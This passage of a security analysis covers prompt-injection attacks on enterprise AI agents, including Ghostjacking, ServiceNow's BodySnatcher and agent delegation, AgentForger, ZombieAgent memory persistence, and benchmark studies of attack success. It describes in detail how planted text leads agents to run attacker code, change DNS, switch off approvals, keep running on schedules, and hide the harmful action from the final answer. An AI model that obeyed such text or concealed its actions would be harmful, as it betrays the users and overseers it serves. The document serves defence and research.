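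### How the vendors replied

Tenet told Sentry about Agentjacking on June 3, 2026. Callahan reports that by June 12 Sentry had added a filter that blocks one specific string of text, but it declined to change the underlying design. Sentry's reason, quoted in The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, was that the problem was "technically not defensible". Tenet objected that attackers could still use any other wording.

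Tenet reported Ghostjacking to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. Its researchers told SC Media that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledge they can't fix the rest "at their end". None of the press reports quotes Cloudflare or Datadog directly, so their positions are known only through Tenet.

Tenet found that a poisoned document could make Claude Desktop send data out of its isolated environment by reusing a network pass from the attacker's own copy of the program. This was a conventional flaw in how the software checked the pass, and Anthropic patched it before the conference.

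Sentry's position is reasonable because it must accept reports from the public and can't reliably recognise every sentence that an agent might obey. Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session, and adds that Anthropic can't know enough about each customer's business to judge every command. But a log service can identify which fields came from outside, and could label them when it passes a record to an agent. Labels would not stop every attack, but they would let the customer's software enforce rules about outside content, which a filter for one string doesn't.

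For now, customers have to do most of the work of securing their agents. Tenet released a free set of configurations called agent-jackstop, which blocks outgoing connections by default and requires approval before the agent runs any command. It covers only Cursor and Claude Code. The network block would stop the downloads in the Datadog and Sentry attacks, but probably not the DNS change, because the agent makes that change through a Cloudflare connection the company has deliberately allowed.

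### The claim about half of the Fortune 500

Coker's report cites Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to Ghostjacking. The claim is based on how many of these companies use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). But a company that uses Datadog and has never connected an agent to it can't suffer the attack.

An attack on a Cloudflare user can succeed only if an agent reads logs that contain outsiders' text, and that agent, or one that relies on it, can change DNS or run commands. The model must also follow the instructions in that text, and no person or rule may stop the action. If a fifth of the Fortune 500's Cloudflare users had connected an agent to their logs, and a quarter of those had also given it write access, the exposed share of the Fortune 500 would be 0.42 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 2.1%, or about ten companies. The fifth and the quarter are invented, but they show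 that far fewer companies may be vulnerable than use Cloudflare.

Tenet's own narrower count is closer to that number. It found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare arrangement, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, or 1.2% of the list. Coker mentions a trillion-dollar technology company and a global payments provider among the organisations known to run it. The count is probably too low because outsiders can't see most of the agents a company runs internally.

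Forkast reports that the DEF CON talk gave a third estimate, of more than 15,000 exposed organisations and 27% of the Fortune 1000 (about 270 companies). Its summary doesn't explain how Tenet arrived at this estimate, which may also be based partly on product use. The count of six confirmed companies is the firmest of the three figures, and the evidence doesn't support "half".

### The Azure DevOps case

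The agents that Tenet hijacked could run commands or edit DNS. In July 2026 another vendor, Manifold Security, showed how far an ordinary code reviewer's permissions can extend. It published the attack on July 21, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com. The attack involved Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing releases, and the official MCP server through which agents use it.

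This attack required access to one project, so a contractor or rogue employee is a more plausible attacker than a stranger. The attacker proposed a code change and put instructions in a hidden comment in its description. Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the web page doesn't display hidden comments, but Azure DevOps includes them in the text it returns to an agent. When a developer asked an agent to review the change, the agent accessed a pipeline in another project, retrieved confidential wiki pages from that project, and posted them under the attacker's proposal.

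The agent had a delegated identity with all of the reviewer's permissions, across every project the reviewer could open. Manifold's demonstration took data without breaking anything, but the same identity could presumably have done more if the reviewer's job included changing releases. Underhill points out that some companies start these reviews automatically, with no developer involved.

Microsoft had a partial protection called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. Its tools applied spotlighting to pipeline and wiki content but not to the descriptions of proposed changes, where the attacker's text was. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report. Applying spotlighting everywhere would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

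The table sets the agents' permissions side by side. All four cases are researchers' demonstrations.

| Case | Who could plant the text | Permissions the agent held | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentjacking through Sentry, June 2026 | Anyone who copied the site's public key | Read error reports; run commands with the developer's full privileges | Ran the attacker's program |
| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Anyone with access to one project | Everything the reviewer could do, in every project | Copied another project's wiki pages to the attacker |
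| Ghostjacking through Cloudflare, August 2026 | Anyone who could send the website a request | Read firewall logs; write through Cloudflare's programming interface | Changed the company's DNS |
| Ghostjacking through Datadog, August 2026 | Anyone who found the site's public key | Read logs; run commands on the engineer's machine | Ran the attacker's program, which sent out credentials |

### Ranking administrative actions

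Some of these permissions are much more dangerous than others. The order below reflects what an attacker could do next, how many systems would be affected, and how much damage would remain after someone reversed the action.

1. Changing DNS and mail routing
2. Granting access rights or exposing credentials
3. Running code
4. Deleting data or systems
5. Changing ordinary configuration

DNS comes first because one edit affects customers, suppliers and outside services that the company doesn't control. Any certificates and passwords an attacker obtains before the edit is reversed also keep working afterwards. IANS therefore recommends human approval for changes to DNS, registrar settings and certificates.

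An agent can quickly use one leaked key to obtain other credentials. In a test described by tl;dr sec, Adan Alvarez gave Claude Code a leaked AWS key, with no guidance specific to AWS. The key belonged to an account for automated releases, which could read a file containing the credentials for a more powerful role. In seven of twelve runs, the agent went from the key to stolen data in about 60 seconds. AWS's activity log is delayed by around five minutes, so an alert based on it would have come too late.

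Granting a role or key ranks below changing DNS mainly because an administrator can usually withdraw the role or key in the system that issued it. This ranking doesn't hold for very broad roles. A role that covers the whole cloud account may include control of DNS, and granting it is at least as serious as any single DNS change.

Attackers have already tried to gain rights through an agent. In February 2026, someone filed two issues in one of Datadog's public code repositories, containing instructions for an AI workflow that sorts incoming issues. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) reports that the instructions were meant to make the agent edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code. This was a real attack, although one part of it, an attempt to post a story in Slack, looks more like a prank or a test.

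The harm hostile code can do depends on where it runs. In an isolated environment with no credentials and no network, it can do very little, but on a developer's laptop it can use everything the developer is signed in to. The same attacker had earlier run code in one of Datadog's automated pipelines. Company-wide rules required review before changes to the main code and prevented pipelines from approving their own work. The attacker added one harmless change to a side branch, and no secrets leaked.

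Deletion ranks fourth here because it gives the attacker no new access, people notice it quickly, and backups can reverse much of it. Some companies would rank it higher because it can stop a business within minutes. If the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backups, deletion belongs at or near the top.

Mistakes in ordinary configuration, such as server sizes or the wording of alerts, tend to cost money or cause short outages. Changing a setting that protects other systems, such as switching off a log or opening a firewall rule, is more like granting access, even if the administration screen shows that setting next to the display options.

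### Are read-only monitoring agents safe?

Ghostjacking suggests limiting agents' access, and IANS recommends that agents that take in logs and alerts be read-only, with no access to DNS, identity systems, deployment pipelines or production. That would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because the agent could not have changed an entry even if the planted text had misled it.

The Sentry version of Ghostjacking shows where this remedy falls short. Sentry has its own agent, Seer, which analyses errors. When a developer's Cursor agent queries Sentry about a problem, Seer reads the error report and returns its analysis. In Tenet's demonstration, the report was false and contained the attacker's "resolution". Seer presented that resolution as its own finding, and Cursor trusted it and ran the malicious program.

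Seer, Sentry's agent, only had to read a stranger's error message and write a diagnosis. Cursor, which had the authority to run code, received that diagnosis instead of the original message. The text was more convincing because it came from a respected product, and a check on its origin would have identified Seer as the author. Under the authorship test, Seer's analysis is as untrusted as the error message it was based on.

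Read-only access limits what the monitoring agent can do by itself, but it protects the system only if no downstream software acts on the agent's output automatically. Limiting that output to a record number and a category from a fixed list would help, but it would also remove the explanation of what went wrong, which is most of what an engineer wants from the report.

If a person reads the report first, it no longer triggers an action automatically, but that person may still make a bad decision. An engineer who sees a plausible fix from a monitoring tool may paste it into a terminal. Jessica Hebenstreit, another adviser quoted by IANS, wants people to review the alerts and logs themselves, without first running them through a model that may give false information. That would be slow for a company with thousands of alerts a day, and many companies bought the agent to avoid this work.

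False information can also do harm when nobody acts on it. Planted text might cause a monitoring agent to classify a break-in as a routine test and report that nothing needs attention. Tenet didn't demonstrate this attack, but it would require no write access and would give the attacker more time before the security team investigated.

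## Ticketing agents, delegation and agents that keep running

A monitoring agent with no write access can still cause a change if another agent acts on its report. Ticketing systems depend on this kind of handover. People usually file tickets when they lack the authority to do something and need someone who has it to act. An employee locked out of an account, for example, writes to the service desk because only the service desk can unlock it. The queue therefore normally contains requests for passwords, access and new accounts, so an agent can't treat such a request as a sign of an attack.

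Nearly every employee can file a ticket, and in many companies customers can too. The people who handle the tickets have much wider access, and so do agents that run with their permissions. The same platform often has other agents that can edit records, manage groups and assign roles, as ServiceNow does. Software with broad permissions therefore processes text from people with very little authority. ServiceNow also lets developers make an agent "public", so that anyone can invoke it without signing in.

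An agent for staff requests can go wrong without an outside attacker. Cross (2026) reports in a short trade-press article, *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, that ServiceNow's own staff talked an HR agent into changing employees' salaries during an internal security test. Cross attributes this to a gap in the agent's permissions. The article gives few details, but this appears to be another case of an agent that can do more than its job requires.

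An attacker can obtain someone else's authority through agents in three main ways:

- Delegation: a weak agent recruits a stronger one, which then works for whoever wrote the text that steered the weak one.
- Impersonation: the platform accepts an attacker as one of its users, and its agents follow the attacker's requests as that user's.
- Creation: an attacker causes a new agent to exist under a real employee's account.

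Delegation between agents is different from delegated identity, in which an agent acts with its user's permissions. The ServiceNow case below involves both.

### Delegation: second-order injection in Now Assist

In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, published a demonstration of an attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, used two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One reads incident tickets and sorts them into categories. The other can read, create and update records in any table that holds tasks, including incidents. Costello put both in a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

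He then set up a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket whose description told the agent to copy a confidential ticket into the new ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator started the sorting agent on the new ticket, it read the description but had no tool to copy the confidential one. ServiceNow's software searched for an agent that did and found the record-management agent, which read the confidential ticket and wrote its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them.

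AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The text an attacker files has no effect until someone else's agent reads it.

Now Assist agents use delegated identity by default, so the agent did the copying with the administrator's permissions, even though a user with almost no permissions had written the instructions. ServiceNow's access rules stopped that user from opening the confidential ticket directly but let the agent open it because the administrator could. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

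The stolen text stayed inside ServiceNow, so closing every outward channel would not have prevented the theft. If a company lets customers view their own tickets through a website, the same edit could also expose the data outside the company. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, where the system could send mail, to email the contents of records. AppOmni doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate of these attacks is unknown.

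Three default settings let the agents find each other. Both language models that customers could choose at the time supported agent discovery. ServiceNow automatically groups agents published to the same channel into a team and marks each published agent as discoverable. According to AppOmni, customers often don't realise that their agents are in a team.

AppOmni adds that the attack succeeds only if the agents' tools run without supervision. The discovery defaults alone therefore don't make every installation vulnerable. But with those defaults, an administrator who lets one tool run unsupervised for convenience may also be making it available to every other agent in the channel.

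ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, based on an interview with him in early 2026, reports that ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello agrees that the model was not at fault. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because the behaviour was expected. He wants discovery to be off by default, so that customers have to turn it on. He thinks only a human check would fully solve the problem, but concedes that this would undercut the automation customers pay for.

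ServiceNow is right that no access check failed, and customers could have supervised the tools or separated the agents. But TechTarget goes too far when it describes the agents as vulnerable "when configured incorrectly", because ServiceNow's own defaults created the team and made its members discoverable. Off seems clearly the better default for discovery, because leaving it on exposes customers who don't know it exists, and those who want it could turn it on in a few minutes.

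AppOmni recommends giving each team only the agents needed for one task. A sorting agent then can't pass work to a record-management agent outside its team, although it can still misuse the abilities of the agents within it. A review of the sorting agent alone would miss this danger because its own tools are nearly harmless. The agent that did the damage received its task from another agent that didn't appear hostile, as when Sentry's agent passed on a false error report.

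ServiceNow has since added "role masking", which restricts an agent with a delegated identity to some of the invoking user's roles. The setting arrived in December 2025 and is now required, according to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. If an administrator limited the sorting agent to the role that ordinary service-desk staff have, it could no longer hand out administrator rights. It could probably still read other people's tickets, because service-desk staff need to, so masking might not have stopped the copying in Costello's first test.

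Customers have little independent evidence on how well these controls work. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no published safety evaluations or third-party tests of ServiceNow's agents.

### Impersonation: BodySnatcher

In Costello's delegation attack, ServiceNow correctly identified the administrator who started the work, but with BodySnatcher, a flaw he found in October 2025, an attacker could impersonate that administrator. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, was published on January 12, 2026.

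The flaw began in ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so ServiceNow has to check whether each message comes from an approved integration and which employee sent it. According to AppOmni, the integrations that ServiceNow added for AI agents used a fixed secret to verify the integration and an email address to identify the employee.

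Both checks were weak. Every customer's installation used the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against any customer. An email address was enough to link a message to an account, without a password or second sign-in factor. Someone with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

These are ordinary authentication mistakes, and Costello judged the risk from them alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could message a support worker in an administrator's name, perhaps asking for a new account. But the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, and the support worker might have become suspicious. The older chatbot was also limited to fixed workflows, each of which a developer had written for one task, such as filing a ticket.

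The AI agents removed that limit. Costello found that the same interface could reach an internal routine that would run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to use, even if the company had never published that agent to a channel. Every installation came with an example agent for managing records, which could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records, so the impersonator could ask the agent in plain English to create an account and make it an administrator.

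Costello did this in his demonstration, then used the normal password-reset page to log in to the new account. This gave him full control of the system, although he had started without an account. With the authentication flaw alone, an attacker would have had to persuade a human support worker to do the same thing.

In this attack, the agent carried out a request from a user whom the platform had identified as an administrator. No one deceived the language model, and training it to distrust retrieved text would not have helped, just as it would not help against a prompt carried in a link.

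An approval step failed for the same reason. The tool that created records was in supervised mode, so the agent paused to ask the user it was working for to confirm before it created the account, and again before it assigned the role. Costello couldn't see these requests, but he knew they would come, so he waited a few seconds each time and sent his approval.

ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* explains that only the person named as a workflow's supervisor can answer the workflow's questions. This prevents a colleague from approving someone else's action, but it doesn't stop an attacker whom the platform mistakes for the supervisor. A prompt on the administrator's phone would have reached the real administrator.

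AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, though that depends on what counts as AI-driven. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2026). GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which supports the view that the agent's powers made the flaw so severe.

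Conventional flaws in the same platform can be just as serious. *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports three flaws of maximum severity, two of which let an attacker run code. *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026) describes another that let someone without an account extract data and gain privileges. Neither report attributes the flaws to agents. In BodySnatcher, by contrast, the agent turned a fairly minor flaw into a complete takeover.

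AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on October 23, 2025, and a week later ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts. The company replaced the shared secret and removed the record-management agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install updates. The Hacker News found no evidence of real attacks. Costello warns that customers may have made the same choices in integrations they built themselves. He recommends requiring a second sign-in factor when an outside identity is linked to an account, which would have stopped this attack at its first step.

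ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* (2026) describes an agent with the same name as the earlier one, but the page doesn't mention that agent, so the two may be different. The agent described here has two fixed roles for data access and asks the user before it changes anything. Its limited roles are more useful against impersonation than the approval step, because they still apply when the person approving is an impostor.

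### Creation: AgentForger

In AgentForger, ChatGPT built the attacker a new agent, whereas BodySnatcher depended on one that the company already had. Zenity, the vendor that found SalesBleed, disclosed AgentForger on July 23, 2026, more than six weeks after OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

OpenAI lets employees create workspace agents by describing them in a conversation. The employee normally chooses a template, connects applications, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it. Zenity Labs found that a link to the real ChatGPT website could open the agent builder with a request already entered. The page then submitted the request automatically, so one click started the process.

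The attack is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker makes a victim's browser send a request to a website where the victim is signed in. The website acts on the request because the session is valid. A forged request usually triggers one action, such as changing a setting. Here the action was a request to build an agent, and the builder carried out all the remaining steps itself.

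The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents and have connected at least one application, such as Outlook or Slack. In Zenity's demonstration, the builder attached the existing connectors to the new agent. No consent screen appeared because the victim had already approved those connections for other purposes. The builder then set Outlook actions to "Never ask", published the agent and gave it a repeating schedule.

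It also opened the preview, which is meant for testing an agent before release. The preview worked on the victim's real accounts with the approval settings already off, so the agent began its first run immediately.

According to Zenity's report, the builder created several hourly schedules, each offset by five minutes from the last. Twelve such schedules cover the hour, so the agent ran every five minutes. This explains why The Hacker News (2026) reports that the agent ran every hour, while The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* gives an interval of five minutes.

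The Hacker News also identifies the product as Agent Builder, a drag-and-drop tool that OpenAI is retiring. Zenity's report is about a different tool, the conversational builder for workspace agents, so Agent Builder's retirement is not relevant to the report.

On each run, the agent checked the victim's mailbox for new messages from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. The attacker could therefore send new instructions at any time without another click from the victim.

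Zenity Labs reports in a second post that its test agent, given these orders, combined mail, chats, files and calendars into a map of the organisation's people, projects and regular meetings. The agent found a draft of acquisition terms, a board presentation about planned job cuts and a file of employees' pay. It also found passwords in Slack that could have given the attacker access to systems the agent couldn't reach.

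The agent could also act in the employee's name. It sent colleagues a Teams message that led to a fake login page, and Zenity tested a request to approve a $242,500 transfer. These were all the researchers' own tests, and they don't show how many colleagues would have believed the messages.

Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), claims that any organisation using workspace agents was exposed until the fix. This is true of organisations, but it overstates how many people an attacker could have exploited. OpenAI leaves workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers, and administrators can restrict who may build and publish them. A company that gave these rights only to a small team would have had few possible victims.

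Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8 by removing the part of the web address that carried the request. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that no abuse was detected.

This fix deals with the automatic submission, but Zenity also criticised the fact that the request that created the agent could switch off the approvals meant to control it. An approval setting offers little protection if the text it is meant to guard against can change it. OpenAI could require the employee to confirm any loosening of approvals on a separate screen that the builder can't operate. The published accounts of the fix don't mention such a change.

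### Instructions kept in memory: ZombieAgent

An attacker can also keep control without creating an agent, by leaving instructions in the memory of one the victim already uses. ChatGPT's memory stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations for use in later answers. *ZombieAgent*, published on January 8, 2026 by the network and application security vendor Radware, shows how a single shared file could add an attacker's rules to this memory.

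In the demonstration, the user gave ChatGPT a file with hidden instructions, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it. The first was to look for a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. After the user had shared the file once, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in new chats.

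OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used connectors, so text in an email could not directly add a rule. But the file did not come through a connector, and ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open the mailbox afterwards, as SecurityWeek also describes.

Another restriction stopped ChatGPT from opening web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory. The attacker's saved rule got around this by directing ChatGPT to an email that contained the rest of the instructions. Each restriction made sense by itself, but an attacker could split the attack across a file, a memory and an email so that no single step violated a restriction.

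This arrangement also let the attacker change the instructions by sending a new email, without changing the rule in memory. AgentForger's agent similarly took its tasks from the victim's inbox.

Radware also changed a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. The user would have little reason to connect the advice with a file they had opened weeks earlier.

In a related attack, ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to those people. Radware (2026) compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The attack does not quite fit that definition, since the attacker's server had to send each message and each recipient had to use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox. However, it would still spread well in a company where everyone uses the same assistant.

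Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them 81 days later, on December 16. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days. The difference may be partly because removing one feature of a web address is easier than deciding when an assistant may use what it remembers.

### Why schedules and memory make access last

Most prompt injection attacks end when the agent finishes its answer. To take something else, the attacker has to plant new text, wait for the agent to retrieve it and hope the model follows it again. A schedule or saved rule removes most of this uncertainty, because the attack needs to succeed only once and the product then repeats the attacker's instructions.

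As with ChatMate's two-way channel into Copilot, the attacker also gains time to learn how the company works and then wait for a large payment or an acquisition. In Zenity's tests, mapping the organisation came before searching for documents.

Stored instructions are also harder to recognise. A schedule in an employee's account looks like one the employee created, and the product treats a saved memory as something the user wanted it to remember. Both are still untrusted under the authorship test, but the record may no longer show where they came from. A company can save the source alongside each memory and require the user's consent before saving anything from a file or web page.

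Fixing a flaw doesn't necessarily remove what an attacker has already installed. Removing a feature from ChatGPT's links prevents new forged agents, but an existing one could keep running. Replacing ServiceNow's shared secret would leave in place any administrator account an attacker had already created. A company that learns of such a flaw needs to search for anything an attacker might have installed or created before the fix.

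### What a company has to revoke

It is better to stop a forged agent and save its settings and logs before deleting it, because OpenAI warns that deletion is permanent. The agent's instructions may contain the attacker's address, and the record of its runs should show what it read and sent. OpenAI gives administrators an interface for retrieving every agent's full configuration, a log of changes to it and a trace of each run. They can also use it to unpublish or delete agents.

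The investigator then has to remove several separate things:

1. The agent, all of its schedules and any copies. AgentForger used several schedules, so removing one would have left the others running. ChatGPT also lets users duplicate an agent.
2. Other ways to start it. A workspace agent can respond to messages in Slack or to a program that holds an access token, and these don't depend on its schedule.
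3. The connections to mail, files and chat. The employee authorised these before the attack, and in some applications an authorisation remains valid after a password change.
4. Anything the attacker obtained or altered through the agent. This includes passwords found in messages, new accounts and roles, and files shared with outsiders.

The last item takes the longest because it depends on what the agent did. If the agent found a password in Slack, the attacker still has it after the agent is deleted. Colleagues who received a message from the agent may have entered their passwords on a fake login page, so the investigation has to cover their accounts too.

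The four cases in this section leave different things behind:

| Case | Authority the attacker used | What could remain afterwards | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order injection in Now Assist | The administrator who started the agent | The planted ticket, copied data and any role the attacker gained | The ticket, the copies and the role, then the shared team that let the agents recruit each other |
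| BodySnatcher | Any user whose email address the attacker knew | New accounts and roles, or an unprotected interface created by an agent | The shared secret and everything created with it |
| AgentForger | The employee who clicked the link | A published agent, its schedules and stolen passwords | The agent, its schedules and connections, and the passwords |
| ZombieAgent | The user who shared the file | Rules in memory and the email they refer to | The rules, the email and the original file |

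The order of cleanup matters for ZombieAgent, because a user who deletes the saved rules but keeps the file may share the file again and restore the rules. OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory, which can help an investigator find the run that saved a bad rule.

A company can only revoke agents it knows about. ServiceNow surveyed more than 3,700 security leaders in 2026, and 29% had found unregistered agents in production. Two-thirds could not automatically stop an agent behaving abnormally. Of the organisations that reported an incident, 36% contained it within 24 hours. An agent on AgentForger's schedule of 12 runs an hour would run 288 times in that period.

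ServiceNow sells software for registering and shutting down agents, so these figures help its business. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since about three-quarters of organisations claimed a complete and current map of what every agent could access, but only 19% could see more than 90% of their agents in real time. Respondents may have been describing their policies more than what they could see in their systems. If so, the real position is worse than they reported.

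AppOmni recommends regularly searching for unused agents, and ServiceNow flags agents idle for more than 90 days. These checks would find forgotten agents like the one in BodySnatcher, which an attacker could start even if the company had never published it. They would miss an agent like AgentForger's, which is never idle for more than five minutes. An administrator would have to find that one by asking employees whether they recognise the agents running under their names.

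## How often agents obey planted text, and how often they leak without it

The cases so far show what planted text can make an agent do, but not how often such attacks fail. Even Ghostjacking's success rate of nine in ten came from a single set-up. Estimating a rate requires counting the failed attacks too. Its meaning then depends on who wrote the attacks, what they knew about the agent and whether they could try again.

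### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for the laboratories that build them, ran a three-week public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

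In each of the competition's 41 scenarios, an agent worked on an ordinary task while the attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a web page or a file. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for work such as finance, healthcare and online sales, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operated a computer through the screen.

An attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a second check scored its answer for concealment. The other nine scenarios used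 only one of these checks.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often, at 4.8%, against agents with business and household tools, the group closest to most enterprise agents. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a computer and 2.5% for coding agents.

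These rates understate how often the models obeyed, because they count only attempts in which the model also concealed the harmful action in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed the action in about 24% of the cases where it obeyed, so its published rate implies that it obeyed in roughly 2% of attempts. A company loses the same data whether or not the agent mentions the action, although a user who notices something odd in the answer can react.

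Other parts of the design favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation, knew which tool call they had to trigger, and could read the agent's reply and revise the text before asking for a judgment. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Calling this an upper bound seems right for a stranger who knows little about the company, but it is less convincing for a skilled attacker, because the average includes beginners and rough first drafts.

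The sponsors also had an interest in the outcome. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies helped design the scenarios. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants so that they couldn't deliberately favor one company's model. It also turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models. In a later rerun, the Chinese model Kimi K2 obeyed 30% of proven attacks with reasoning on and 35% with it off, so the other models might also have done slightly better with reasoning.

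### The same request in different words

A model can refuse every attack in a test and still obey the same request when someone phrases it differently. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim gave agents a made-up secret, a rule against disclosing it and a web page to summarise. The page contained text meant to make the agent send the secret to an outside address. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to send, so nothing left the machine.

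Rahman and Kim tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with ten types of attack that placed an open request in a page. They tried each type 20 times, and all 200 attempts failed. They then rewrote one type in seven ways, disguising the secret as a routine technical value or the outside address as a trusted one. Two of the rewrites worked every time. The success rate across the original and its seven rewrites was 40%.

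The exact wording mattered as much as the underlying idea. Five paraphrases of one successful version had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who picks three of the five at random has about a 96% chance that at least one works. That estimate rests on only five paraphrases with ten trials each, but the range of results shows that testing a single wording can be misleading.

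Rahman and Kim also found that new disguises were hard to invent. Thirteen pages built around new ideas failed in all 130 trials. Some of the same ideas worked up to 60% of the time when the researchers added them to a page that had already succeeded. A proven page is therefore worth sharing or selling, and an attacker can use it without understanding why it works.

In another test, removing the confidentiality rule raised the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. This suggests that the rule gave little protection against these attacks. The model processed the planted text as part of its task and never identified it as a request for a secret.

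The study is good evidence that an agent can score 0% on overt attacks and still have a serious weakness, but its percentages don't apply to current products. GPT-4o is an old model, and the others in the study were small. The agent also took only one step and already had the secret in its context, while an attacker usually has to make an enterprise agent find the secret first. No attack worked in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product itself.

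### Leaks that don't appear in the answer

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often a leak leaves a trace in the agent's answer. They studied link previews as a way to get planted text into an agent's context. They planted instructions in a page's title, description, body or link text, then asked an agent to summarise the page.

The agent sent private data to the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs with planted text (88%). It never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages, so the planted text caused the leaks. In 95% of the leaks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

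In half of the runs, the instructions told the agent to split the secret into four parts and send them separately. This made each request look less suspicious, but the agent sometimes lost track of the longer instructions. Something reached the server in 60% to 90% of these runs, depending on where the text was planted, compared with at least 97% of the other runs.

All 480 runs used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with the secret already in its context and almost no instructions about security. Lan and colleagues describe this setup as favourable to the attacker, but elsewhere call their rates a lower bound because they used simple attack text. These descriptions can't both hold for a company running a current model with normal protections. The finding about silent leaks is more useful than the 88% rate, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run,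 whichever model it uses.

### What replaced AgentDojo

For some time, researchers compared agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 629 test cases in which agents use tools while reading planted instructions. AgentDojo doesn't test coding or computer use, and it doesn't require concealment. It also receives no regular updates, and a fixed test loses value as developers learn to defend against its attacks.

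Gray Swan used the competition to build a successor benchmark that covers all three kinds of agent and requires concealment. It plans to add new attacks through further competitions. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic switched to a version of this benchmark after its models almost reached the maximum score on an older Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI has also dropped two of its own earlier tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

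SafeClawArena extends AgentDojo by testing agents on real platforms rather than in software written for the test. Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on three platforms for always-on agents, and the overall attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70%, depending on the platform and model. These rates are not directly comparable with the competition's, because the tasks also include malicious add-ons and tampering with an agent's memory. Even the lowest rate is far above the rates for the same developers' models on planted text alone, which suggests that tests of the model miss much of the risk in the surrounding software.

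### The newest system cards

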